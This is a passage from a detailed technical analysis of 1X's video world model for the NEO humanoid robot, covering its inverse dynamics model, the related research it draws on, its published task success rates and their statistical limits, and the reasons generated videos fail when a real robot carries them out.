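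Across the tasks, 1X sees a connection between changes that improved the videos and changes that improved the robot's success. The scrubbing result supports this, but the chips result shows that the connection may not hold for every task.

### How much comes from the internet?

1X credits internet pretraining for much of NEO's ability to handle unfamiliar objects and tasks, but all three model versions in its ablations had that pretraining. The ablations included no version trained only on egocentric video and NEO recordings, so they don't directly measure how much internet video contributes.

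1X singles out dish scrubbing as the task at which only the full model succeeded. This implies that at least one version that skipped the egocentric stage sometimes managed the other unfamiliar tasks, such as ironing or opening a sliding door. Those versions were trained only on internet video and a set of NEO recordings that consisted almost entirely of picking and placing. Unless the remaining 1.3% of the recordings included the right movements, the ability to do these tasks most likely came from internet video.

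Jang and colleagues found something similar with GR1. They fine-tuned a pretrained video model on 2,884 recordings of the robot picking and placing, then used it to generate clips of new behaviours, including ironing and opening a microwave. A conventional robot policy trained on those clips averaged 43.2% across 14 new behaviours, compared with 11.2% for the same type of policy trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. The knowledge of how to iron must have come from outside GR1's recordings, but this experiment also didn't include a video model without pretraining for comparison.

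*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* compares video models trained on the same robot recordings from different starting points, a comparison that 1X's post lacks. The researchers trained 14-billion-parameter models and measured their loss on recordings kept out of training. A model that started from random parameters had a loss of 0.40. Starting from Wan, which had internet pretraining, reduced the loss by about two-thirds, to 0.13. A third model started from the Large Video Planner, a pretrained model intended for robot planning, and reached 0.10. Some runs in this set of tests ended before their planned finish. A lower loss means better video prediction, but it does not guarantee that a robot will succeed at more tasks.

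A model pretrained on general video may still gain a lot from further pretraining on robot video. *OpenWAM* (2026) compared ordinary Wan with a version that had this further pretraining. After the same later training, two types of policy using the “robot video” version had success rates of 97.8% and 96.6%, which were 29 and 34 percentage points higher than with ordinary Wan. 1X trained its January model on only 70 hours of robot video in addition to its general pretraining, and later founded its World Model Lab on the view that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem".

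## How is the generated video converted into movements?

The generated clip is made of pixels, but NEO's motors need numbers many times a second, such as target angles for the elbow and finger joints. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) estimates these numbers from the pixels. If it underestimates how far the elbow straightens, the hand will stop short of the orange, even if the clip was good.

### What the model has to estimate

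A forward dynamics model predicts what will happen if a robot makes a certain movement, as 1X's 2025 world model did. An inverse dynamics model works backwards from the result to the movement. It takes two frames that lie $W$ frames apart and estimates the actions that led from one to the other:

$$p_\phi\big(a_t,\, a_{t+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t+W-1} \;\big|\; o_t,\, o_{t+W}\big)$$

- $o_t$ is the earlier frame and $o_{t+W}$ the later one.
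- $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, a list of numbers with a command for each joint. The formula assumes one action per frame, although a robot may receive commands more often than that.
- $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $p_\phi$ is a probability distribution. It gives a higher probability to actions that are more likely to have produced the change between the frames.

A policy also outputs actions, but it has to choose them based on the current image and a request. An IDM's task is easier because its input also shows the result of the action. If the hand is 20 cm to the left of the orange in one frame and 12 cm to the left in the next, it has moved 8 cm to the right, whatever the person wanted done with the orange.

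The output is a distribution because two frames do not always determine a single movement. Suppose the orange hides NEO's thumb. In half of the training recordings that look like this, the thumb's command was 10 degrees, and in the other half it was 50. A model trained to minimise its average squared error would output 30 degrees, which never occurred. A model of the whole distribution can output a value near 10 degrees on some runs and near 50 on others.

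1X does not list which numbers make up one of NEO's actions. Each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, so if each degree of freedom takes one command, the hands alone would need 44 numbers at every step, or 352 for eight steps.

### Two frames, eight apart

1X sets $W$ to 8. 1X doesn't give the video's frame rate, but at 16 frames per second, for example, the two frames would be half a second apart. The model doesn't receive the frames in between.

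The size of this gap is a compromise. If an arm moves slowly across the image at 10 pixels per second, it shifts by only 0.6 pixels between neighbouring frames at that frame rate, which is easy to confuse with a flaw in the image. Over eight frames it shifts by 5 pixels. But with a wider gap, more movements can happen that neither frame shows. A finger could tap the counter and return to its starting position within half a second, and the two frames would look the same as if it had stayed still.

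Both frames first go through Depth Anything, an existing model that estimates how far away each part of an image is. 1X uses the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each frame. A second network, the flow-matching head, takes both embeddings and outputs the actions.

1X doesn't explain why it chose a depth model, but a plausible reason is that movement towards or away from a camera is much harder to measure than sideways movement. A hand 10 cm wide and 50 cm from a camera might appear 100 pixels wide in the image. If the hand moves 5 cm sideways, it shifts by 50 pixels, but if it moves 5 cm directly away from the camera, it shrinks by only 9 pixels. NEO has to move its hand away from the camera to reach an object on the far side of a counter. A network that has already learned to estimate distance from shading, size and perspective should be more sensitive to such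 small changes in the image.

1X adapted its two-frame design from Jang and colleagues, who used an image encoder called SigLIP-2 that was trained to match pictures with text. This training rewards a network for recognising an orange, but perhaps less for detecting that the orange is 3 cm further away. 1X has not published a comparison of its own encoder with SigLIP-2, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

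### How the head produces actions

The head learns by flow matching, as Wan's video models do, but it turns noise into a series of actions instead of a clip. 1X does not print its formula. In the usual form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert v_\phi(A_s,\, s,\, z_t,\, z_{t+W}) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert_2^2\Big], \qquad A_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,A$$

The recorded actions $A$ replace the clip, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The number $s$ sets the mixture of the two. The formula for video used $t$ for this, but here $t$ stands for the frame. The embeddings of the two frames, $z_t$ and $z_{t+W}$, replace the caption and the first frame, and $v_\phi$ is the head's estimate of the change from noise to actions.

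To recover actions from a new clip, the software starts from noise and adjusts it in small steps, using the head's estimates, until $s$ reaches 1. For example, an elbow command on a scale from −1 to 1 might start at −0.5. If the head estimates a total change of 1.1 at each of ten equal steps, each step adds 0.11 and the command ends at 0.6. Another run on the same frames might start at 0.9, follow an estimated change of −0.28 and end at 0.62. The results differ slightly because the starting noise is different.

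### Averaging the estimates

1X smooths out such differences by averaging over several noise samples and over overlapping windows. The first window might cover frames 0 to 8, the next frames 1 to 9, and so on. If the window moves one frame at a time, as it did in the work of Jang and colleagues, most commands appear in eight windows. Here are six invented estimates, in degrees, of the elbow angle at frame 10:

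| Window | First noise sample | Second noise sample |
|---|---|---|
| Frames 8 to 16 | 41 | 43 |
| Frames 9 to 17 | 42 | 45 |
| Frames 10 to 18 | 40 | 41 |

The six elbow angles for this frame add up to 252 degrees, so the software commands the elbow to move to their average, 252 / 6 = 42 degrees. Without averaging, it might use 45 degrees for this frame and 41 for the next, and the arm would shake.

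How much averaging helps depends on whether the estimates' errors are independent. If they were, averaging 32 estimates (eight windows with four noise samples each) would reduce the typical error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. But the windows all come from the same clip. If the video shows NEO's forearm slightly too long, all 32 estimates may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that. The ends of the clip also get less smoothing because fewer windows cover them, and only one includes the first command.

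Averaging can spread a quick movement over several frames. Suppose the fingers snap shut at frame 20 according to one window, frame 21 according to a second and frame 22 according to a third. The averaged command closes them by a third at frame 20, two-thirds at frame 21 and completely at frame 22. The slower closing hardly matters when picking up an orange, but it could when catching a falling object.

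Averaging also loses part of the benefit of flow matching. In the example of the hidden thumb, separate runs would give angles of about 10 or 50 degrees, both of which are real possibilities. Their average is again about 30, the same angle a model trained on squared error would predict. Averaging therefore works best when the samples are slight variations of one movement, which is more likely over eight frames than over a whole task.

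### Why random movements make good training data

1X trained the IDM on 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random play. This data would be poor for training a policy by imitation, because the policy would also learn the robot's mistakes, such as knocking over a cup.

The same recording is a correct example for an IDM because it contains the frames before and after the arm hit the cup, and the commands the arm received in between. At 16 frames per second, 400 hours would contain about 23 million overlapping pairs of frames, although neighbouring pairs are nearly identical.

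Random movement also covers positions that don't come up in chores. A robot that only picks things up from tables rarely raises its elbow above its shoulder or turns its palm outwards. But the video model may generate such a movement when someone asks NEO to steam a shirt, and the IDM has to interpret it. 1X writes that the varied data lets the IDM "faithfully track NEO's motions anywhere", but gives no figure for the IDM's accuracy.

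Such variety may not be necessary. Jang and colleagues trained the IDM for their GR1 humanoid only on the robot's pick-and-place recordings, then used it to recover actions from clips of hammering, wiping, stacking and folding. Adding the resulting data raised the GR00T N1 policy's average success rate on those four tasks from 37% to about 46%. An IDM can apparently transfer between tasks to some extent, because hammering and lifting use the same joints.

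A camera doesn't record force, so more training data cannot teach an IDM to infer it from video. When NEO irons a shirt, its arm looks almost the same whether it presses lightly or hard. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports that its IDM cannot infer force control from colour images and is less accurate when there is little visible motion. The same should be true of any IDM that works only from frames, including 1X's.

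1X trained the IDM on frames from a real camera. When NEO carries out a request, the video model generates every frame except the first, and the generated frames may show smeared fingers or a forearm that changes length. 1X doesn't say whether it also trained the IDM on generated frames.

### Using the IDM to judge videos

1X also uses the IDM to choose between checkpoints of the video model, because a clip that looks better to a person may not give better movements. Each checkpoint generates video for a situation in which NEO's real actions were recorded. 1X then runs the IDM on the generated video and compares the recovered actions with the real ones.

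A step-by-step comparison would be too strict. If NEO waits for a moment in the generated clip before it reaches for the orange, every later action will be out of step with the recording, even though the movement is the same. 1X uses dynamic time warping instead, a method that may match one step with several steps in the other series. For two series $a$ and $b$, it fills in a table using this rule:

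$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\big\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\big\}$$

$D(i,j)$ is the lowest total difference between the first $i$ steps of one series and the first $j$ steps of the other. The first cell contains only its own difference, and the last cell gives the distance between the two series. With many joints, a distance between the full lists of joint commands at steps $i$ and $j$ replaces $|a_i - b_j|$.

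If the generated robot starts one step late, the joint positions recovered from the video might be 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 when the true positions are 0, 1, 2, 3.

| True ↓ / Recovered → | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last cell is 0, so the distance is zero even though the timing differs. Dynamic time warping matches the first true step with both zeros and then continues in order, whereas comparing the first four steps one by one would give 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The method still penalises errors in position. If the hand stopped short and the recovered positions were 0, 1, 2, 2, the distance would be 1.

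This is a sensible test for 1X's purpose because it measures the combined output of the video model and the IDM, and NEO depends on both. However, it compares that output with only one recorded way of doing the task, so a clip in which NEO correctly picks up the orange with its other hand would get a bad score. The test also needs recordings with known actions. 1X doesn't specify which ones it used, but if they resembled the NEO fine-tuning data, almost all of them showed picking and placing. The checkpoint that is best at those tasks may not be the best at ironing.

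To check for impossible movements, 1X combines the IDM's metrics with rejection sampling, in which a program generates a candidate, tests it, discards it if it fails and tries again. For example, if the elbow in a clip turned 80 degrees in half a second, or 160 degrees per second, and the motor's limit were 120 degrees per second, the program would reject the clip. If a quarter of all clips passed the test, it would have to generate four on average to find an acceptable one. On one task, 1X tried a different method, generating several videos and executing the best.

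1X does not name the metrics. A check of speeds and joint limits might miss some impossible clips, because the IDM was trained only on movements that NEO had made. Given a clip in which the forearm bends in the middle, it may output the closest movement in its training data, which would pass the check. Disagreement between noise samples could be a better warning, because the estimates would probably scatter more when the frames matched nothing in the training data. 1X has not said publicly whether it uses this method.

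### What 1X took from UniPi and DreamGen

1X names two earlier systems as models for its method. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first, UniPi, as a way to use video as a common format for planning. A video model generated the steps of a task from an image and an instruction, and a small IDM converted the frames into commands for a simulated arm.

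In one test, the arm had to paint blocks by putting them in coloured bowls and then place them as instructed. UniPi succeeded in 60.1% of attempts at "place X in Y" instructions that were not in its training data, compared with 13.2% for the best of four methods that did not generate video. In a simplified version of UniPi, giving the video model the robot's current view as the first frame raised success on familiar instructions from 13.2% to 52.4%. 1XWM also starts its videos from the robot's current view.

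UniPi's evidence for real robots was weaker. Du and colleagues generated videos from photographs of a real setup, but no real arm carried out the movements. Instead, a program judged success from the last frame of each video. Generating a highly realistic video could take a minute.

DreamGen, the second system, introduced most of the features of 1X's IDM, including the pair of frames, the sliding window and flow matching, but used its IDM for a different purpose. The IDM added actions to generated clips, and a separate policy then learned from the clips and actions together. Only that policy ran while the robot worked. Jang and colleagues considered it infeasible at the time to run the most advanced video models alongside a robot policy in real time.

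| | UniPi (2023) | DreamGen (2025) | 1XWM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the IDM | Small convolutional network | SigLIP-2 encoder and diffusion transformer | Depth Anything backbone and separate flow-matching head |
| Training objective | Mean squared error | Flow matching | Flow matching |
| Training data for the IDM | Simulated recordings | Usually the same robot recordings as for the video model | 400 hours of unfiltered NEO data |
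| Use of the recovered actions | A simulated arm carries them out | A policy learns from them | NEO carries them out |

1X thus combined DreamGen's kind of IDM with UniPi's way of using it. This makes a single mistake matter more, because NEO makes the movement that the IDM outputs for one clip, and nothing later in the process corrects it. A policy that trains on thousands of labelled clips can tolerate some bad labels, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. However, 1X doesn't have to generate a set of clips and train a policy on them before NEO can attempt a new request. Generating the 240,000 samples for DreamGen's largest simulated experiment took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs.

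That experiment also gives an idea of how good such labels are. The generated data was useful, but clearly worse than real demonstrations. A policy trained only on generated clips and recovered actions averaged 20.6% across 24 simulated household tasks. The same type of policy averaged 49.6% with 300 real demonstrations per task, and 57.6% with both.

### Is the video or the translation at fault?

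When a robot fails to do what a prompt asked for, the video may have been wrong or the IDM may have recovered the wrong actions from it. Jang and colleagues tested this by replaying recovered actions on a simulated copy of GR1. They found most of the problems came from the videos, and concluded that better video models could improve results considerably.

A year later, *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* found the opposite on simple tasks. Its system, VERA, succeeded in 60% of attempts to push or pick up a named object with a real Panda arm. In the failed attempts, the generated videos consistently showed the robot completing the task, but the recovered actions did not follow them closely enough. The two studies used different robots and IDMs, so they don't directly contradict each other. It would also make sense for the translation to become the weaker part as video models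 improve.

VERA's developers had already tried to make this part more accurate. A conventional IDM, which they call a direct IDM, is a network that takes frames and outputs actions with no built-in knowledge of how robots move. Their alternative predicts a Jacobian for each pixel, a small table that specifies how far the pixel will move if each joint turns slightly:

$$\delta p = J(p, o)\,\delta a$$

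Here $o$ is the current image, $p$ is a pixel, $\delta a$ is a small change in the robot's commands and $\delta p$ is the resulting shift of the pixel. To recover an action, a separate program first measures how every pixel moved between two generated frames, which is known as optical flow. The software then finds the change in commands that best explains all the shifts at once:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_{p} \big\lVert J(p,o)\,\delta a - v(p) \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta a \rVert_2^2$$

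The measured shift of each pixel is $v(p)$, and $\lambda$ is a small number that discourages unnecessarily large movements.

For example, take one joint and three points along a forearm, and ignore $\lambda$. According to the Jacobian, the points move by 2, 4 and 6 pixels for every degree the joint turns, since points further from the joint travel further. In the generated video they move by 4.2, 7.8 and 12.1 pixels. The joint rotation that best fits these measurements is (2 × 4.2 + 4 × 7.8 + 6 × 12.1) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 112.2 / 56, or about 2.0 degrees. Each measurement is slightly off, but together they give a good estimate, and a real image provides thousands of measurements.

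The researchers compared this Jacobian IDM with a direct IDM modelled on UniPi's, using the same video model for both.

| Simulated task | Dimensions of the action | Success with direct IDM | Success with Jacobian IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 74.4% | 92.5% |
| Tasks with a Panda arm | 7 | 0% | 94.0% |
| Turning a cube in a robotic hand | 16 | 0% | 70.0% |

The researchers credit the Jacobian for this improvement, but judging by their measurements, optical flow also appears to have contributed a lot. They also tested a direct IDM that received the optical flow as an input. For the robotic hand, the error in the recovered actions was 0.063 with the ordinary direct IDM, 0.044 with flow added and 0.031 with the Jacobian, so adding flow accounted for more than half of the improvement. For the Panda arm, the direct IDM with flow was more accurate than the Jacobian version,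 with an error of 0.09 compared with 0.19.

In a controlled test with simulated fingers, the direct models became less accurate as the number of joints grew and the amount of data stayed the same. The same problem could affect NEO, because its hands have many joints and 1X's IDM is a direct model, but 1X may have avoided it by collecting more data. Researchers are still working on this part of the design. *OpenWAM*, a framework from October 2026, also includes separately trained models that link video and actions.

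### When the arm is partly out of view

A first-person camera adds another difficulty because it may show NEO's hands and forearms but not its elbows and shoulders, and the same view of a forearm can fit several positions of the rest of the arm. *StableIDM* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that first removes the background, then estimates the direction in which the visible part of the arm points, and uses earlier frames to fill in what is missing.

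StableIDM uses the current and previous frames but no later frame, unlike the definition at the start of this section. This is possible because its actions are mainly joint angles, which are largely visible in the current image. A motor's force or speed would be harder to infer from a single position.

The researchers tested StableIDM on recordings of a two-armed robot and counted a prediction as correct only if every joint and gripper value was close to the true one. When the arm filled less than 15% of the image, it was correct 30.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the best earlier model. Its average error on these images was still more than three times as large as when more of the arm was visible (0.493 compared with 0.142).

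Li and colleagues then ran a test much like what NEO does. A video model generated clips of a robot grasping objects, different IDMs recovered the actions, and a real robot carried them out without correcting itself. Every IDM received the same clips, but the success rate ranged from 11.5% with a basic network to 42.3% with the best earlier model and 53.8% with StableIDM. The choice of IDM can therefore decide whether a given video leads to a successful grasp. StableIDM's lead over the best earlier model is less certain. The published percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 26, and if each IDM was tested 26 times, StableIDM was ahead by only three grasps.

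In another test, the researchers recovered actions from real recordings instead of generated video and replayed them on the robot, so any failure had to come from the IDM or the execution. StableIDM succeeded in 47.4% of attempts on average, compared with 37.7% for the best earlier model. 1X has not published such a test for NEO. It would show how often the robot fails even when the video is perfect.

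## What did 1X show NEO doing, and how often did it succeed?

In January 2026, 1X published videos of NEO doing chores and the results of a test in which the robot attempted each of eight tasks 30 times. The videos show a wider range of activities, but only the test results show how often NEO failed.

### The demonstrations

In its press release, 1X named five demonstrations: packing a lunch box, operating a toilet seat, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. The caption of a photo sent with the release also mentions an air fryer. In its technical post, 1X grouped its clips under grasping, new behaviours, two-handed tasks and human interaction, and showed the generated videos next to footage of what NEO then did.

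| Demonstration | What 1X says about the robot training data | Did 1X publish a success rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a lunch box | Some objects were unfamiliar | No |
| Operating a toilet seat | No earlier examples | No |
| Opening a sliding door | No earlier examples | Yes, from 30 attempts |
| Ironing a shirt | No earlier examples | Yes, from 30 attempts |
| Brushing a person's hair | No earlier examples | No |
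| Using an air fryer | Nothing specific | No |
| Two-handed tasks in general | Ability not included | No separate rate |
| Tasks involving another person | Ability not included | No separate rate |

Packing a lunch box consists of picking things up and putting them down, which is what nearly all of NEO's recordings show. It therefore tests whether NEO can do a familiar action with unfamiliar objects. Most of the other tasks, such as ironing and hair brushing, require different movements.

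A clip of NEO brushing someone's hair shows that the robot can do it at least once, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. If NEO succeeded at a task only 10% of the time, a film crew that recorded 20 attempts would still have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of filming at least one success, and the published clip might look the same as one of a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten. 1X calls these clips "anecdotal examples" and does not say how many attempts it filmed or how it chose among them. The missing success rate matters most for hair brushing, where a failed attempt could hurt someone.

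The side-by-side clips add some evidence, because a success is unlikely to be luck when NEO's arm follows the same path as the arm in the generated video. 1X says that the generated and real videos generally agree well, but it gives no measure of how closely or how often, and it had good reason to choose matching clips for its launch.

### The test of eight tasks

1X had NEO try eight tasks 30 times each, for a total of 240 attempts. 1X's chart has numbers only for the two tasks at which NEO never succeeded. It shows the other six results as bars without numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

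| Task | Was it like NEO's training recordings? | Result in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grab a bag of chips | Yes | Above zero |
| Steam a shirt | No | Above zero |
| Open a sliding door | No | Above zero |
| Iron a shirt | No | Above zero |
| Use a watering can | No | Above zero |
| Scrub a dish | No | Above zero |
| Draw a smiley face | 1X does not say | 0 |
| Pour cereal | 1X does not say | 0 |

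1X also used the first six tasks to compare versions of its model. Drawing and pouring are almost certainly out of distribution, since neither is a pick-and-place task.

NEO therefore failed in at least 60 of the 240 attempts, not counting any failures at the other six tasks. 1X prints only one success rate above zero for a single generated video. It comes from a separate experiment, in which NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts.

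The tasks were also shorter than their names suggest. Each attempt used a single five-second video, which is too short for ironing a whole shirt. "Iron shirt" probably meant something like moving the iron across part of the fabric, and "steam shirt" a similar pass with a steamer. 1X does not define success for any of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the shirt had to become smoother or NEO only had to make the right movement. 1X also does not say whether NEO started with the iron, the watering can or the cereal box already in its hand.

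1X publishes short labels such as "scrub dish" instead of the full prompts. If engineers tried several wordings before the test and kept the one that worked best, NEO could do worse when an owner phrases the request differently.

### How much 30 attempts can show

The chart's error bars extend one standard error above and below each result. For a success rate, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

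where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of attempts. With 15 successes in 30 attempts, it is about 9 percentage points, so the error bar runs from 41% to 59%.

Bars of this length are easy to misread because the true rate lies outside them about a third of the time. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. The results in the table are examples, not 1X's figures. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when there are few attempts.

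| Successes in 30 attempts | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3 points | 1% to 17% |
| 9 | 30% | 8 points | 17% to 48% |
| 15 | 50% | 9 points | 33% to 67% |
| 24 | 80% | 7 points | 63% to 90% |

Thirty attempts per task are enough to distinguish a task that NEO usually completes from one that it rarely does, but too few to rank tasks with similar success rates. If NEO opened the door in 21 of 30 attempts and steamed the shirt in 15 of 30, the success rates would differ by 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so the difference could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error for a single task to 3 points would take about 280 attempts at a success rate of 50%.

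The formula breaks down for drawing and pouring. With no successes, $\hat p$ is 0 and so is the standard error, which would mean that the result was certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be if NEO still had a 5% chance of failing every time:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The data are thus compatible with a true success rate for pouring cereal anywhere from zero to about 9.5%. Even the highest rate in that range would be little use to an owner, but the difference matters to 1X because it wants NEO to learn from its occasional successes.

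These calculations cover only chance variation between attempts at a task under the same conditions. When 1X compared model versions, it kept the robot and the setting for each task the same. It does not say whether the eight-task chart reuses attempts from that comparison, or whether the conditions varied more. If NEO opened one door 24 times out of 30, the interval of 63% to 90% would apply only to that door. NEO might fail every time on a heavier door with a recessed handle, and more attempts at the first door would not reveal that.

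1X describes the success rates as "stable" across different kinds of action. If "stable" means similar from one task to the next, the claim is hard to square with two of the eight tasks having no successes, and 30 attempts per task are too few to show that the other six have similar rates.

### What 1X means by a new task

When it announced its World Model Lab in June 2026, 1X wrote that NEO could now generalise to "completely unseen tasks with zero-shot execution". Zero-shot means the model attempts a task without having trained on examples of it. For 1XWM, this can only refer to examples recorded on the robot, since the internet video it trained on very probably included people ironing, for example.

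A request can be new to NEO in several ways. A strangely shaped jar may be a new object, but picking things up is in NEO's recordings. Ironing is missing from the recordings but common in human video. Balancing a lunch box on an upturned mug while pushing a door open with one elbow is probably rare in both. The demonstrations 1X names are probably all like the first two examples.

Still, 1X set out to show that a robot can use what a model has learned from videos of people, and ironing is a fair test of that because the robot data contained almost nothing similar. Learning from such videos is also useful for a household robot, since they show people doing most chores. But success at ironing is weak evidence that NEO can do tasks that people rarely film.

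Human footage of a task is not enough to ensure that NEO can do it either, and how often people film a task is a poor guide to NEO's success. There must be plenty of video of people pouring cereal and drawing smiley faces, but NEO failed at these tasks 30 times out of 30. It had some success at steaming a shirt, which people probably film less often.

### Can NEO carry out any prompt?

Daniel Ho, an AI researcher at 1X, said in the press release that "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". This is close to literally true, because the system can produce some movement for almost any request, but a fully autonomous action can still fail at the task, for example if the arm knocks over the cereal box it is reaching for.

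In the same press release, 1X goes further and promises to turn any request into a "capability". In ordinary use, someone who has the capability to pour cereal can usually pour it. 1X's own test shows that the claim is false by that standard. On its research page, 1X more accurately invites people to ask NEO anything and watch it "attempt" the task.

The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) repeated the claim that NEO can handle completely novel tasks and attributed it to 1X. eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) used weaker wording, describing the robot as "attempting" such tasks, and said that pouring and drawing remain difficult. Neither publication reported a test of its own.

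1X chose the eight tasks, so even perfect results on them would not have justified the word "any". A fairer test would use many more requests, drawn at random from those that owners make. Even if the eight tasks had been a random sample, some success at six of them would be compatible with NEO having a realistic chance at anywhere from about 41% to 93% of all requests. Narrowing that range would require new tasks, because more attempts at the same eight would barely affect it.

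Many ordinary requests also take longer than five seconds, and the chance of success falls quickly when a job requires several movements. Suppose packing lunch takes four movements, failures are independent, and NEO cannot correct a mistake. If each movement works 80% of the time, the whole job works 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. At 50% per movement, the figure falls to about 6%. Retrying would help when a failure does no damage, such as when NEO reaches for an orange and misses, but not when it drops a glass and breaks it.

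### Tests by people outside 1X

All the success rates come from 1X, which chose the tasks, ran the robot and judged the results. No independent test of the January system appears to have been published.

The best-known outside trials took place before the January release. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes the operator-controlled test with the Wall Street Journal. During a day with the reporter Joanna Stern, NEO put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded Stern's sweater and fetched water from a fridge. The article also cites a robotics blog's account of a session with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in which NEO lost its balance and could not pick an object up from the floor, and a person again had to finish the tasks.

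Stern's trial was in October 2025, so it cannot confirm or contradict the results 1X published the following January. But it is a reason to ask whether an operator was involved in any NEO video. 1X says the robot acted autonomously in the 1XWM demonstrations. The measured failures make that easier to believe, because a skilled operator would probably have poured some cereal at least once in 30 attempts.

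Later commentary has not supplied the missing measurements of 1XWM. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised the hardware of NEO's new hands but judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. Vargas assessed the product as it was in July and did not measure 1XWM.

Few outsiders have been able to test NEO, because home deliveries have barely begun, if at all. Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile from an investment firm, states that initial consumer deployments have started but does not give the number of homes. Owners will be able to try their own requests in rooms that 1X did not arrange. To test 1XWM in particular, they will also need to know when it is controlling NEO, rather than Redwood or a human operator.

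## Why does a convincing video sometimes fail on the robot?

A generated video can show NEO doing exactly what the person asked, and the real hand can still miss the object. According to 1X, generated videos tend to be too optimistic about depth and about whether NEO will finish the task. They can look plausible while breaking real-world constraints in ways that are hard to see. Other failures are easier to predict because they appear in the video. When 1X gave its model the prompt "pull tissue", for example, the video occasionally showed NEO picking up the whole tissue box.

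### Telling the failures apart

An engineer can look for the cause of a failed attempt by comparing the generated video, the actions the IDM recovered from it, and a recording of what NEO did.

| What went wrong | Generated video | Recovered actions | Real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video shows the wrong task | NEO lifts the tissue box | Match the video | NEO lifts the tissue box |
| The video shows an impossible success | The fingers only brush the orange, but it rises with them | Match the video | The hand rises and the orange stays on the counter |
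| The video misjudges depth | NEO grasps the orange | Fit the arm in the image, but stop the hand 3 cm too soon | Looks much like the video until the fingers close on air |
| The IDM makes a mistake | NEO grasps the orange | Bend the elbow less than the arm in the video does | The arm leaves the path shown in the video |

Software could check the actions against the video by posing a 3D model of NEO at the recovered joint angles and drawing it over each frame. If the drawn arm doesn't line up with the generated arm, the IDM has probably made a mistake, but the generated arm may also have a shape that no real arm can take. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), a test of video models for robotics, describes clips in which a distorted arm appears to reach its target, while a real arm at the recovered joint angles would put its hand somewhere else. *RoboProbe* (2026) warns that an IDM may fail on deformed robots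 or unfamiliar movements, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the video was bad.

Depth errors are the hardest to locate because the drawn arm can line up with the image even when the hand is at the wrong distance. The engineer would need to measure how far away the orange was. The engineer should also check the joint sensors, since NEO may not have followed its commands, and the orange's starting position, since someone may have moved it during the 12-second wait.

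*RoboWM-Bench* measured how much the video and the IDM each contribute to failures. The researchers recovered actions from real recordings of a robot arm's successful attempts and replayed them in simulated copies of the scenes. The actions completed the task 95.7% of the time. With generated clips, success at picking up an object fell from 100% to 50% even with the best video model, and success at putting one in a drawer fell from 90% to 20%. Each task had only ten attempts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of these failures therefore began in the video, although the IDM may also have been less accurate on generated frames.

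Many of the bad clips showed a task succeeding in a physically impossible way. In one, the fingers only touched an object, yet it rose with them. The researchers also converted clips of human hands into robot movements and recorded how far each attempt got. With Nvidia's Cosmos model, the robot touched the object in 90% of attempts to put it on a plate but lifted it in only 20%. A large depth error would usually have prevented contact, so bad grasps probably caused these failures.

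*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of eight video models on 101 simulated tasks. Most failures came from phantom grasps, in which the robot appears to hold something it has not gripped, or from arms that moved or changed shape in impossible ways.

### Why one camera leaves distance uncertain

A camera records the direction that light comes from but not how far it has travelled. An object's width in the image is

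$$w = f\,\frac{W}{Z}$$

where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 500, an orange 7 cm wide at a distance of 50 cm appears 500 × 7 / 50 = 70 pixels wide. An orange 8.4 cm wide at 60 cm also appears 70 pixels wide. A hand that reaches for the small, near orange when the real one is large and far away will stop 10 cm short.

An image contains other clues to distance, such as shadows, the edge of the counter and NEO's own hand, whose size doesn't change. A video model can learn to use them, but its training objective penalises differences between images and doesn't require exact distances. If the hand in a clip ends up 2 cm behind the orange, few pixels change and the penalty is small, but the grasp fails.

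With two cameras side by side, the same object appears in slightly different places in the two images. The shift between them, called disparity, is

$$d = f\,\frac{B}{Z}$$

where $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With the cameras 6 cm apart, the near orange shifts by 500 × 6 / 50 = 60 pixels and the far one by 50, so software can tell them apart without knowing how big either orange is.

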